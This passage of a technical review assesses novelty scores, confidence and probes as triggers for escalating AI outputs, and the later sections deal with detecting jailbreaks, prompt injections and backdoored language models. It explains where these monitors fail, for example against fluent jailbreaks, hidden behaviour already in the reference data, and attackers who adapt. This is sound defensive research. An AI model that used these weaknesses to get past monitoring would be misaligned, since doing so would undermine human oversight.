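Novelty does not appear in this condition, so it matters only as evidence about p or q. This supports Guérin and colleagues' choice of target, but that target counts all errors equally and ignores whether the reviewer would do better. Suppose the model errs 30% of the time (p = 0.30), the reviewer errs 5% of the time (q = 0.05), an error costs $100 and a review costs $10. Escalation then saves $15 on average. If the case is so strange that the reviewer errs 25% of the time, escalation loses $5 on average.

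When an input belongs to a class the model was never taught, every label the model can give is wrong, so the two criticisms imply the same detection target. An operator may also want to know that images are coming from a new X-ray machine before anyone has checked the model's answers on them. Li and colleagues are right that a detector used for this purpose should test for the change in distribution directly.

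But they don't recommend flagging every shift. They write that users may often prefer a model that handles images from different hospitals to one that only flags them. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about covariate shift, where a new input may or may not cause an error.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured how many classifier errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two network architectures for each. They paired each familiar dataset with nine others, giving 54 scenarios: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. They knew which images were familiar, so they could simulate the perfect detector.

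With new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed the rest because they were on familiar images. It caught a smaller share under covariate shift and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

These results depend on the mix of cases. If a share π of cases is new, and the model's error rates are e_new on new cases and e_old on familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches

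π e_new / (π e_new + (1 − π) e_old)

of all errors. The share of its escalations that are errors is simply e_new. With equal numbers of new and familiar images, new classes only and a 7% error rate on familiar images, it catches about 93% of errors. If only 1% of cases are new, it catches less than 13%. A perfect novelty trigger could therefore miss most of a deployed model's errors.

The brightened photographs show the other problem. At the first step, the classifier still labels 80.4% of the images correctly, so about four in five escalations would be unnecessary.

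### Changing the target changes the ranking

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in the 54 scenarios. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used activations. Outside-the-Box flags activations that fall outside boxes drawn around the training activations. The other four used the classifier's output scores, two of them after clipping unusually large activations.

The comparison used OOD inputs as the target in one run and errors in the other. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no similarly clear lead in catching OOD inputs. The benefit of clipping was also easier to see with errors as the target. A designer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors. The comparison used the best threshold for each monitor in each scenario, which an operator would not know in advance.

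Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also criticize the usual OOD tests for rewarding a score when it accepts familiar images, even if the classifier mislabels them. They propose judging a score by the error rate among the cases the model still answers, averaged over all thresholds. Lower values are better, and a more accurate classifier also improves the result.

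The model gets four of the ten invented cases from the first section wrong, an error rate of 40%. Escalating the four cases with the highest novelty scores leaves two errors among the other six, or 33%. The error rate among the remaining cases averages about 45% across all cutoffs from zero to nine escalations, slightly worse than the 40% expected from escalating at random. A score that ranked all four errors first would average 11%.

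Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on image classifiers, under several kinds of shift. The maximum softmax probability, the simplest form of output confidence, performed best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and similarly reports that elaborate alternatives have rarely beaten such simple scores at detecting errors. It adds that Mahalanobis distance and similar scores are aimed more at OOD inputs.

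### Summaries and translations

Output confidence works less well when a model generates text from unfamiliar sources. In a 2022 study of a BBC news summarizer, Ren and colleagues compared distances between activations with the perplexity of the model's output, which is a form of output confidence, not an input-space score.

They averaged the activations for the source text into one vector and those for the generated text into another. For each vector they computed a relative Mahalanobis distance, using a broad collection of web text to fit the second Gaussian. Both distances are activation scores because they use the summarizer's own activations.

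Output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 for telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles, which is worse than guessing. The distance for the source text reached 0.828, and the distance for the generated summary reached 0.958. A common failure, in which the summarizer produced only "All images are copyrighted" for some CNN articles, may help explain the gap. That stock phrase is probably easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low even though it looks nothing like a normal summary.

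The researchers also tested an English-to-French translation model on nine kinds of text. The table compares the AUROC of the source-text distance with translation quality for seven of the nine. The researchers measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Translations of familiar test sentences scored 0.674.

| Text | AUROC for novelty | Translation quality |
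|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Medicine | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Computing | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

None of the methods Ren and colleagues tested detected the legal texts as OOD, and the best AUROC was 0.511. They suggest this is because legal texts resemble the training data on the surface. In the legal sample, 48.8% of the distinct words also occurred in a sample of the training data, a higher share than for any other kind of text, including the familiar test sentences.

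The distance measure failed to detect the legal texts as OOD, but the model translated them better than anything else, so an operator looking for bad translations would not have wanted to escalate them. By contrast, the 2014 news was fairly novel by this measure, although the model translated it better than the familiar sentences.

Across the seven kinds of text, more novelty mostly goes with worse translations. Within a single kind, it says little about which sentences the model will translate badly. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the familiar sentences and the nine other sets, the correlation of the source-text distance with quality ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. For output perplexity it ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. (They reversed the signs, so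 positive values mean that a score predicts quality in the expected direction.)

For summaries, the better signal depends on how unfamiliar the source is. The next table gives the correlation with human ratings.

| Source | Output perplexity | Distance for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 0.256 | 0.053 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.186 | 0.177 |
| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.214 |
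| Chat dialogues | 0.068 | 0.314 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 |

The distance barely predicts quality on familiar articles, and perplexity barely predicts it on chat dialogues. Each single-source figure is based on only 100 summaries, so the exact values are uncertain. The distance predicts quality best when all sources are combined, partly because it identifies whole sources that the model handles badly. Human ratings averaged 0.698 out of 1 for BBC articles and 0.376 for chat dialogues.

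### Answering selectively

Ren and colleagues then used the scores for selective generation, in which the model withholds the answers with the worst scores. They converted perplexity and distance into percentile ranks and added them. For summaries, the combined score had a correlation of 0.415 with human ratings, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. Distance alone had a correlation of 0.385, which is most of that gain. The combined score also gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate (the share of answers withheld).

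The combined score removed Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. Nearly all the BBC and CNN news articles remained until the model was withholding about 30% of its answers. The score also rated two of the "All images are copyrighted" summaries among the worst for CNN articles, and human raters had given both the lowest possible rating.

For translations, perplexity alone worked better than the distance until the model was withholding about 65% of its answers. Few operators could review so many, so output confidence would usually be the better single trigger for this model. Adding the distance still raised the correlation with quality across all texts from 0.286 to 0.361.

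Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, found that a detector can remove many OOD texts without improving the translations that remain. They used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Mahalanobis distance, with a threshold that rejected 20% of familiar texts, gave these results for two kinds of shift:

| | New subject matter | Different language |
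|---|---|---|
| Familiar texts, no filter | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| OOD texts, no filter | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Share of OOD texts removed | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| Remaining OOD texts | 43.1 | 20.6 |
| All remaining texts | 45.4 | 55.3 |

The language shift involved mistakes such as giving Catalan text to a model for Spanish. The model translated these texts so badly that removing them raised overall quality from 50.1 to 55.3. The models translated texts on new subjects, such as medicine or law, almost as well as texts on familiar ones. Removing most of the texts on new subjects lowered overall quality slightly, from 46.2 to 45.4.

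One of their own scores measures how far the model's output probabilities are from uniform. Filtering by it removed only 23.0% of the texts on new subjects but raised the quality of the rest from 43.3 to 46.8. Filtering by another measure of output confidence, the average probability of the most likely word, lowered the quality to 33.4.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A newer experiment with radar images found the same mismatch in classifiers. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize ten kinds of object in simulated images with heavy random noise added. They then measured nearest-neighbour distances between activations and set a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images.

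In the four networks examined closely, this flagged 48% to 92% of simulated images without the noise, yet accuracy on them remained high. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, but accuracy on those was lower. The simulated images were new to the networks but probably also easier, since they lacked the noise. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the four, though this set had only 114 images.

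Other studies find that distance from the training data does predict error. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) predicts the number of fungal species in soil. The 10% of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total error and lay 0.83 standard deviations farther from the training data than the rest. If the distances in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72. *MIST* (2025) trains a network to estimate how strongly variables in a dataset depend on each other. Its error was larger and its confidence intervals were less reliable on new datasets whose activations were farther from those of the training examples.

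The difference may depend on what makes an input unfamiliar. Distance from the data should predict error when more distant inputs present conditions the model hasn't learned to handle, but not when the unfamiliar feature is irrelevant to the task or makes it easier, as the missing noise probably did.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) studies a problem governed by a repeating pattern. The training data and the pattern together determine the answers to 56.3% of one set of test queries. These queries had an average distance of 1.16 from the training data, against 0.82 for the rest, and a nearest-neighbour detector abstained on both groups. The paper counts the abstentions on the determined queries as false alarms, but a particular model may not find an answer even when the data determine it.

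But an ensemble of six neural networks failed equally on both groups, so escalating its answers would have been justified. A formula that included the pattern answered the determined queries almost exactly, so escalating its answers to them would have been unnecessary. This is why Guérin and colleagues define scope separately for each model.

An operator needs an error probability to apply the cost condition above, and a distance alone doesn't provide one. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of models that predict forces between atoms, describes a distance measure that detects new atomic configurations. The measure's developers say they have not yet calibrated it against prediction error.

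### Thresholds for unknown threats

An operator can tune a threshold on past errors, but a novelty trigger is supposed to catch problems that nobody has seen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. Their team overlaps with that of Guérin and colleagues, and they used the same three datasets, two architectures and nine kinds of shift or attack, which they call threats. They tested four monitors on each of the six classifiers, 24 in all, and the monitors' task was always to detect the classifier's errors.

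Each threshold was tested on new familiar images and new examples of one threat. It had first been tuned on four collections of labelled images: familiar images alone, and familiar images combined with examples of that threat, of the eight other threats, or of all nine.

Tuning on familiar images and the coming threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats made the result worse, apparently because their scores varied so much that they hid the coming threat's pattern. With those eight included, adding the coming threat made no significant difference. When the coming threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone worked best overall. These images still provide examples of errors because the classifiers get some of them wrong.

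The measure used for tuning also mattered. The common F1 score combines precision, the share of rejected cases that are errors, with recall, the share of errors that are rejected. In 116 of 864 early experiments, maximizing F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. If 90 of 100 tuning cases are errors, for example, rejecting all 100 gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95.

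Dang and colleagues recommend the geometric mean instead:

√(recall × specificity),

where specificity is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. Rejecting everything makes specificity 0, so the measure is also 0. Thresholds tuned this way balanced missed errors and false alarms better than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers.

The study compares how the methods rank across many experiments, so it shows which tuning method tends to rank highest but not how large the loss from an unknown threat will be. It also makes published results that report only AUROC less convincing, because an operator who hasn't seen the threat may not be able to find a good threshold.

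### Missed errors and unnecessary escalations

The table lists typical mistakes of each kind of trigger when the goal is to catch wrong answers.

| Trigger | Errors it tends to miss | Correct answers it tends to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs, and on blurred images that a likelihood score rates as ordinary | Answers to inputs with a harmless change of style, format or background |
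| Activation novelty | Errors whose activations look typical of the wrong class, such as dogs labelled as cats | Answers to inputs that change the activations but not the answer, such as radar images without the usual noise |
| Output confidence | Confident errors, often on new inputs | Answers to ambiguous inputs where the model's first choice is right |

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) found an example of confident errors when it tested a classifier of surgical instruments on images from a different collection. When the classifier labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on the new ones. The activations of the new images also clustered near those of graspers, so a check based on distance to the nearest class might miss many of them too.

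Both novelty triggers are weakest at catching errors on familiar inputs. An input score gives no basis for flagging these errors, because the inputs aren't unusual. BoneXpert's six large errors in Tübingen, for instance, were on images it had trained on. An activation score can catch some, because a familiar image that the model misreads may produce activations unlike those of any class.

Guérin and colleagues improved Outside-the-Box by removing misclassified training images from its reference data. One of their classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional map of the activations, such images often lay far from the rest of their class. Leaving them in the reference data stretches the boxes and makes the monitor accept similar mistakes. Removing them raised the average share of errors caught across the 54 scenarios from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed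 at about 68%. An operator with labelled reference data can do the same with almost no extra effort, though the gain is small.

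## Can unusual prompts or activations reveal attacks and hidden behaviour in language models?

Plainly worded harmful requests aren't unusual, but a well-trained model refuses most of them. To get past the refusals, an attacker has to add something to the request or tamper with the model. Either may make the input or the activations unusual, so attacks are one of the more promising targets for a novelty trigger.

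A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email it is summarizing. A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a cue, which can be a single word or a style of writing.

### Perplexity filters

Some automated jailbreaks search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a language model gives them very low probabilities, which means they have high perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas measured a perplexity above 1,000 for nearly 90% of the strings from one such method, GCG.

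Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whether a perplexity filter could stop GCG. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without added strings, so by design the filter let all of those requests through and responded only to the gibberish. On five language models, it caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts. A version that scored ten tokens at a time caught all of them.

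The filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token version flagged 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% for the ten-token version. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many harmless requests unacceptable. They thought the filter could still be useful if it passed suspicious prompts on to other defences, which would make it a trigger for escalation.

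Very small oddities can raise perplexity a lot. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237. The misspelling "goodd" raises it to 1,045, above a threshold of 1,000, even though the meaning stays the same.

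None of these studies reports a separate false-alarm rate for code, web addresses, mathematical notation or less common languages, so an operator whose users often paste code or write in Polish would need to measure that rate on those users' prompts.

### Attacks in fluent language

Attackers can use fluent text as well as gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes injections that tried to make Gemini send a user's passport number to the attacker. One automated method added random tokens to the injected text, while two others used a language model to write fluent text.

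On Gemini 1.5, a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless emails detected 69% to 75% of the gibberish injections and none of the fluent ones. On Gemini 2.0, it barely helped even against gibberish, which succeeded 97.8% of the time with the filter and 98.6% without it. Part of this difference may arise because the Gemini 2.0 figures are success rates for the single most effective injected text, rather than the share of texts detected, and an attacker needs only one text that the filter misses.

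In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on six open-weight models, using 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary, fluent language. In 3,000 runs at five thresholds, no prompt's perplexity was high enough to trigger the filter, though a separate rule based on token ratios blocked 27% of the runs. The jailbreaks had perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most ordinary requests.

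The Gemini report also tested an internal signal in a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. It measured whether injected instructions diverted the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. At a loose threshold with a 10% false-positive rate, this method detected 87% of gibberish injections and 69% of fluent ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the perplexity tests, which used a different model and false-positive rate. They show that an injection can read normally and still detectably change the model's internal processing. A separate safety classifier did better in the same test.

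### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a model that reviews expense claims may approve one because the receipts add up and another because it contains a phrase that a backdoor has linked to approval. Both claims may read normally.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is the problem of telling such cases apart. The designer collects trusted cases, in which the model appears to answer for the right reasons, and fits a novelty score to the model's activations on them. The trigger then flags any new case whose activations differ too much from these. In the two-by-two table of input and activation scores, the target is an ordinary input with new activations.

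The calculation is the same as for any other activation score, so it can't distinguish a new way of reaching an answer from a new subject. If all the trusted claims are for train tickets, an honest claim for a hotel may also produce unfamiliar activations. The method works only if the hidden behaviour changes the activations more than ordinary differences between inputs do.

### "Quirky" language models

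Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to have a hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt named a character like Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule if it named a character like Bob. The rule gave the right answer only some of the time.

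The detectors were fitted only on Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested on separating Bob prompts from Alice prompts among the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of an operator who can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

In an earlier version of the experiment, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind the project. But every trusted prompt named Alice, so a detector could succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names, and a text search for "Bob" would have worked equally well. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The test prompts used names of both kinds that were missing from the trusted data, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. With this change, detection using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's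 activations was as hard as before or harder on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

They tried many combinations of features and scores. Besides the activations themselves, the features included:

- attribution, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one of its components produced a different output
- the effect of such changes on a probe that predicts the model's answer
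- the features of a sparse autoencoder
- the output of a normalizing flow

The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. Some detectors could also use the unlabelled test cases, as an operator could when reviewing a month of logs.

The next table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten tasks, both averaged over detectors and for the best one.

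| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
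| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Arithmetic was easy for both models, and some detectors separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Llama never learned the quirk for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so its low results on those three don't count against the detectors. It did learn the quirk for populations and sentiment, yet the average detector did no better than guessing on either. A further problem with the science questions was that even normal test cases differed greatly from the trusted data, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

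No detector worked on every task and model. Among detectors fitted on trusted data alone, the highest average AUROC across tasks was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama, each from a different method. Among detectors that also used the unlabelled test cases, the best scores were 0.936 and 0.791. The figures for the best detector on each task rely on hindsight, since an operator looking for an unknown behaviour couldn't tell which detector or layer to choose.

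Most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so the choice of formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active in the trusted data. Detection worked best where the two kinds of prompt produced clearly separate groups of activations. EleutherAI's plots for Mistral showed these groups well separated on the populations task but not on the sentiment task.

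The detectors responded to more than wrong answers. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and 0.790 where it doesn't. Like any novelty trigger, this one would therefore escalate many correct answers. The operator may want this, because a model that reaches a correct answer for a bad reason may get later questions wrong.

### A sparse-autoencoder detector

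Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to detect unsafe behaviour by modelling safe behaviour more closely. Solving an equation and refusing a harmful request are both safe, but they probably use different parts of the model. Their method therefore splits the safe cases into groups and compares each new case with the nearest group, instead of describing all safe activations with a single mean and covariance matrix.

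It first converts each activation vector h into a longer vector z with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|,

where D(z) is the reconstruction of h from the features. The second term penalizes active features, so only a small share of them, about 100 in some models, is active for any one case. The simpler of the paper's two detectors then works as follows:

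1. **Cluster.** K-means, a standard grouping algorithm, sorts the feature vectors of about 206,000 safe cases into 50 to 200 clusters. The average of each cluster is its centroid, μ_c.
2. **Mask.** The method counts how often each feature is active across all the safe cases. It keeps the k most frequent ones and ignores the rest.
3. **Distance to centroid.** For a new case, the method finds the nearest centroid using all the features. The novelty score is the sum of |zⱼ − μ_cⱼ| over the k features it kept.

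Suppose there are four features, the mask keeps the first two, and the centroids are (5, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 4, 2, 0). A new case with z = (5, 4, 0, 3) has a squared distance of 18 from the first centroid and 29 from the second, so the method assigns it to the first. Its novelty score is |5 − 5| + |4 − 1| = 3.

The fourth feature is 0 at both centroids and 3 in the new case, but it doesn't count towards the score. The method can therefore miss a behaviour whose only sign is a feature that safe cases never use. The count of new features in the "quirky" experiments is meant to detect such features. The mask also removes noise from thousands of rarely used features. It raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B, and made little difference on the other four models.

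The next table compares the method with plain Mahalanobis distance and with a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. The unsafe cases come from three collections: requests for harmful content, toxic language, and jailbreaks generated by eight methods. The last three columns give the share of unsafe cases caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. All figures are averages over the three collections.

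| Model | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, autoencoder | AUROC, probe | Caught, Mahalanobis | Caught, autoencoder | Caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.982 | 26.4% | 28.7% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 67.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 | 40.9% | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 42.9% | 95.7% |
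| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 42.1% | 53.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.983 | 64.1% | 26.4% | 94.2% |

The autoencoder method has a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, but mostly by a small margin. Over the five larger models, it averages 0.904 and Mahalanobis distance averages 0.893. The paper's second detector, which learns a separate mask for each cluster, averages 0.909. The probe's lead over the autoencoder method is moderate in AUROC but large at a usable threshold, where the probe catches at least 87% of unsafe cases on every model, compared with 26% to 68% for the autoencoder method.

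Even these results probably overstate how well the novelty scores work. The researchers chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples that an operator facing an unknown threat wouldn't have. The method also reads the activations at the last token of the model's response, so it can stop a response from reaching the user but can't escalate a prompt before the model has answered it.

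### New but harmless

A more serious problem appeared when Chen and colleagues added everyday scenes for the model to complete and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe data. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe cases, the autoencoder method flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless cases, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the AUROC for separating unsafe cases from all the harmless ones was below 0.5, and the detector tended to rate unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text.

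They found a way to correct this with labelled examples. Unsafe cases and new harmless cases tend to fall into different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the score separately in each cluster:

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c,

where s(x) is the original score. They fitted a_c and b_c using 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, along with many familiar safe cases. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model and reduced false alarms on the new harmless text to 4.1% or less.

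The corrected detector no longer measures only novelty, because it also uses about 3,000 labelled unsafe examples (one per cent of the unsafe cases) to identify which clusters tend to contain such cases. The harmless test cases came from the same two sources as the examples used for the correction. Another kind of harmless text might set off the detector again, so an operator who launches a new feature or enters a new market should expect to repeat the correction.

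### Layerwise fingerprints

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a detector that needs only 200 clean examples. It is based on the idea that activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a prompt that diverts the model causes an unusual jump somewhere. The location of the jump isn't known in advance, so the detector checks every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer.

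For each layer ℓ, the method computes the change in activations, δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ. It compares each component of this change with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the clean examples:

s_ℓ = √( Σⱼ ((δ_ℓⱼ − μ_ℓⱼ) / σ_ℓⱼ)² ).

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between components. The method then puts the layer scores on a common scale and collects them in a vector z, which has 28 to 48 entries for the four models in the study. The final score is the Mahalanobis distance of z from its average over the clean examples, this time including correlations between layers. If this score exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message.

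The method can work with so few examples because it has two stages. 200 examples are too few to determine all the correlations between the 4,096 activation values in a layer of Llama 3 8B, but they are enough to roughly estimate the correlations among 32 layer scores, especially since the method also pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. The extra computation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

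The researchers trained 14 backdoors into each of four models. When a prompt contained the cue, some backdoors made the model express negative sentiment and others made it refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often, on average, the detector missed prompts containing the cue, and how often it flagged clean prompts.

| Model | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
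| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 15.7% |

One backdoor on Llama and one on Qwen2.5 14B account for much of those models' average miss rates. The detector missed about 77% of cases for each backdoor. Without these two, the averages are 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for Qwen2.5 14B. A novelty score can't detect hidden behaviour that is already in its reference data. On Llama, the behaviour had also started to appear on clean prompts, so prompts with and without the cue produced very similar activations.

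The detector flagged every prompt injection that consisted of ordinary text. It also caught all injected code in emails, where code is out of place. When the model was answering questions about code, the detector caught 43% of injected code on Llama and between 88% and 100% on the other models. The detector also needed reference data from the same kind of task, since general instructions did not work as a reference for emails or code.

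The threshold should have flagged 10% of clean prompts, but the actual rates were between 12.5% and 22% across the three kinds of attack. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in a sample of 200. For a single threshold, chance should usually shift the rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so part of the excess is probably systematic. One possible cause is that the threshold was set on the same 200 examples used to calculate each component's mean and standard deviation, which would make new clean prompts look slightly more unusual than those examples.

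An attacker who knows how the detector works can also make it less effective.

### Harmful requests in ordinary words

The layerwise detector caught 92% to 100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, 62% to 100% of milder role-play prompts, and 65.5% to 99% of GCG prompts. The signal from jailbreaks was strongest in the first few layers, which the researchers attribute to unusual patterns of tokens. The detector may therefore be reacting partly to odd text that an input score could also detect. The study didn't test a perplexity filter on the same prompts, so its results don't show how much activations add beyond an input score.

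As a control, the researchers submitted 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The detector flagged only 27% of them on Llama 3 8B, not far above its false alarm rate. An operator who relied on the detector with this model would have to trust the model to refuse the rest.

On Qwen2.5 14B, the detector flagged 92% of the same requests. The researchers conclude that the larger model recognizes harmful content even when the wording is ordinary. That may be right, but the detector might also flag an innocent question about poisons or explosives if the 200 clean examples contain nothing like it. This is a realistic possibility because the autoencoder detector raised false alarms on new harmless text. Harmless requests of similar length, style and subject would test it, but the control doesn't include any.

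## What do probes trained on labelled examples add?

A novelty score rises with any departure from the reference data, harmful or not, whereas a probe's score rises the more a case resembles the labelled harmful cases. This difference probably explains why the probe did so much better than the novelty scores in the tests of the autoencoder detector.

### Training and running a probe

A designer collects prompts labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), passes them through the deployed model and stores the activations at a chosen layer. A prompt with n tokens gives n vectors, x₁ to xₙ. The simplest probe averages over them:

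p = σ( (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ + b ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The averaging is one form of pooling. The function σ, called the logistic head, turns the pooled result (the logit) into a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the weights w and the offset b, to minimize the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

In use, the trigger fires when p exceeds a threshold τ.

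Suppose the pooled activations have two components, with means of 0 and variances of 9 and 1 on ordinary prompts, and training has given the probe weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = −3. A prompt at (6, 0) gets p = σ(3), or about 0.95. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 36/9 = 4, and if the activations are Gaussian, about one ordinary prompt in seven is at least that far out. A prompt at (0, 6) gets p = 0.05 but has a squared distance of 36. The probe flags only the first prompt, and a novelty trigger set for 1% false alarms flags only the second. Flagging the second prompt is useful if the second component reflects a kind of harm that nobody labelled, but it is a false alarm if that component reflects a new language or subject.

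Probes, like activation novelty scores, take little compute to run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

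The researchers had GPT-4o write the training examples. At first it relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they had it invent situations and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded ambiguous examples and ones that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor". The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

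The tests used six other collections, including medical transcripts, messages about mental health and conversations involving software tools. Of six pooling methods, the best was attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Averaging did almost as well, and using only the last token did worst. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the probes used about a millionth of the computation.

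However, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that most of these monitors could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the results partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although its labels largely matched those of human annotators.

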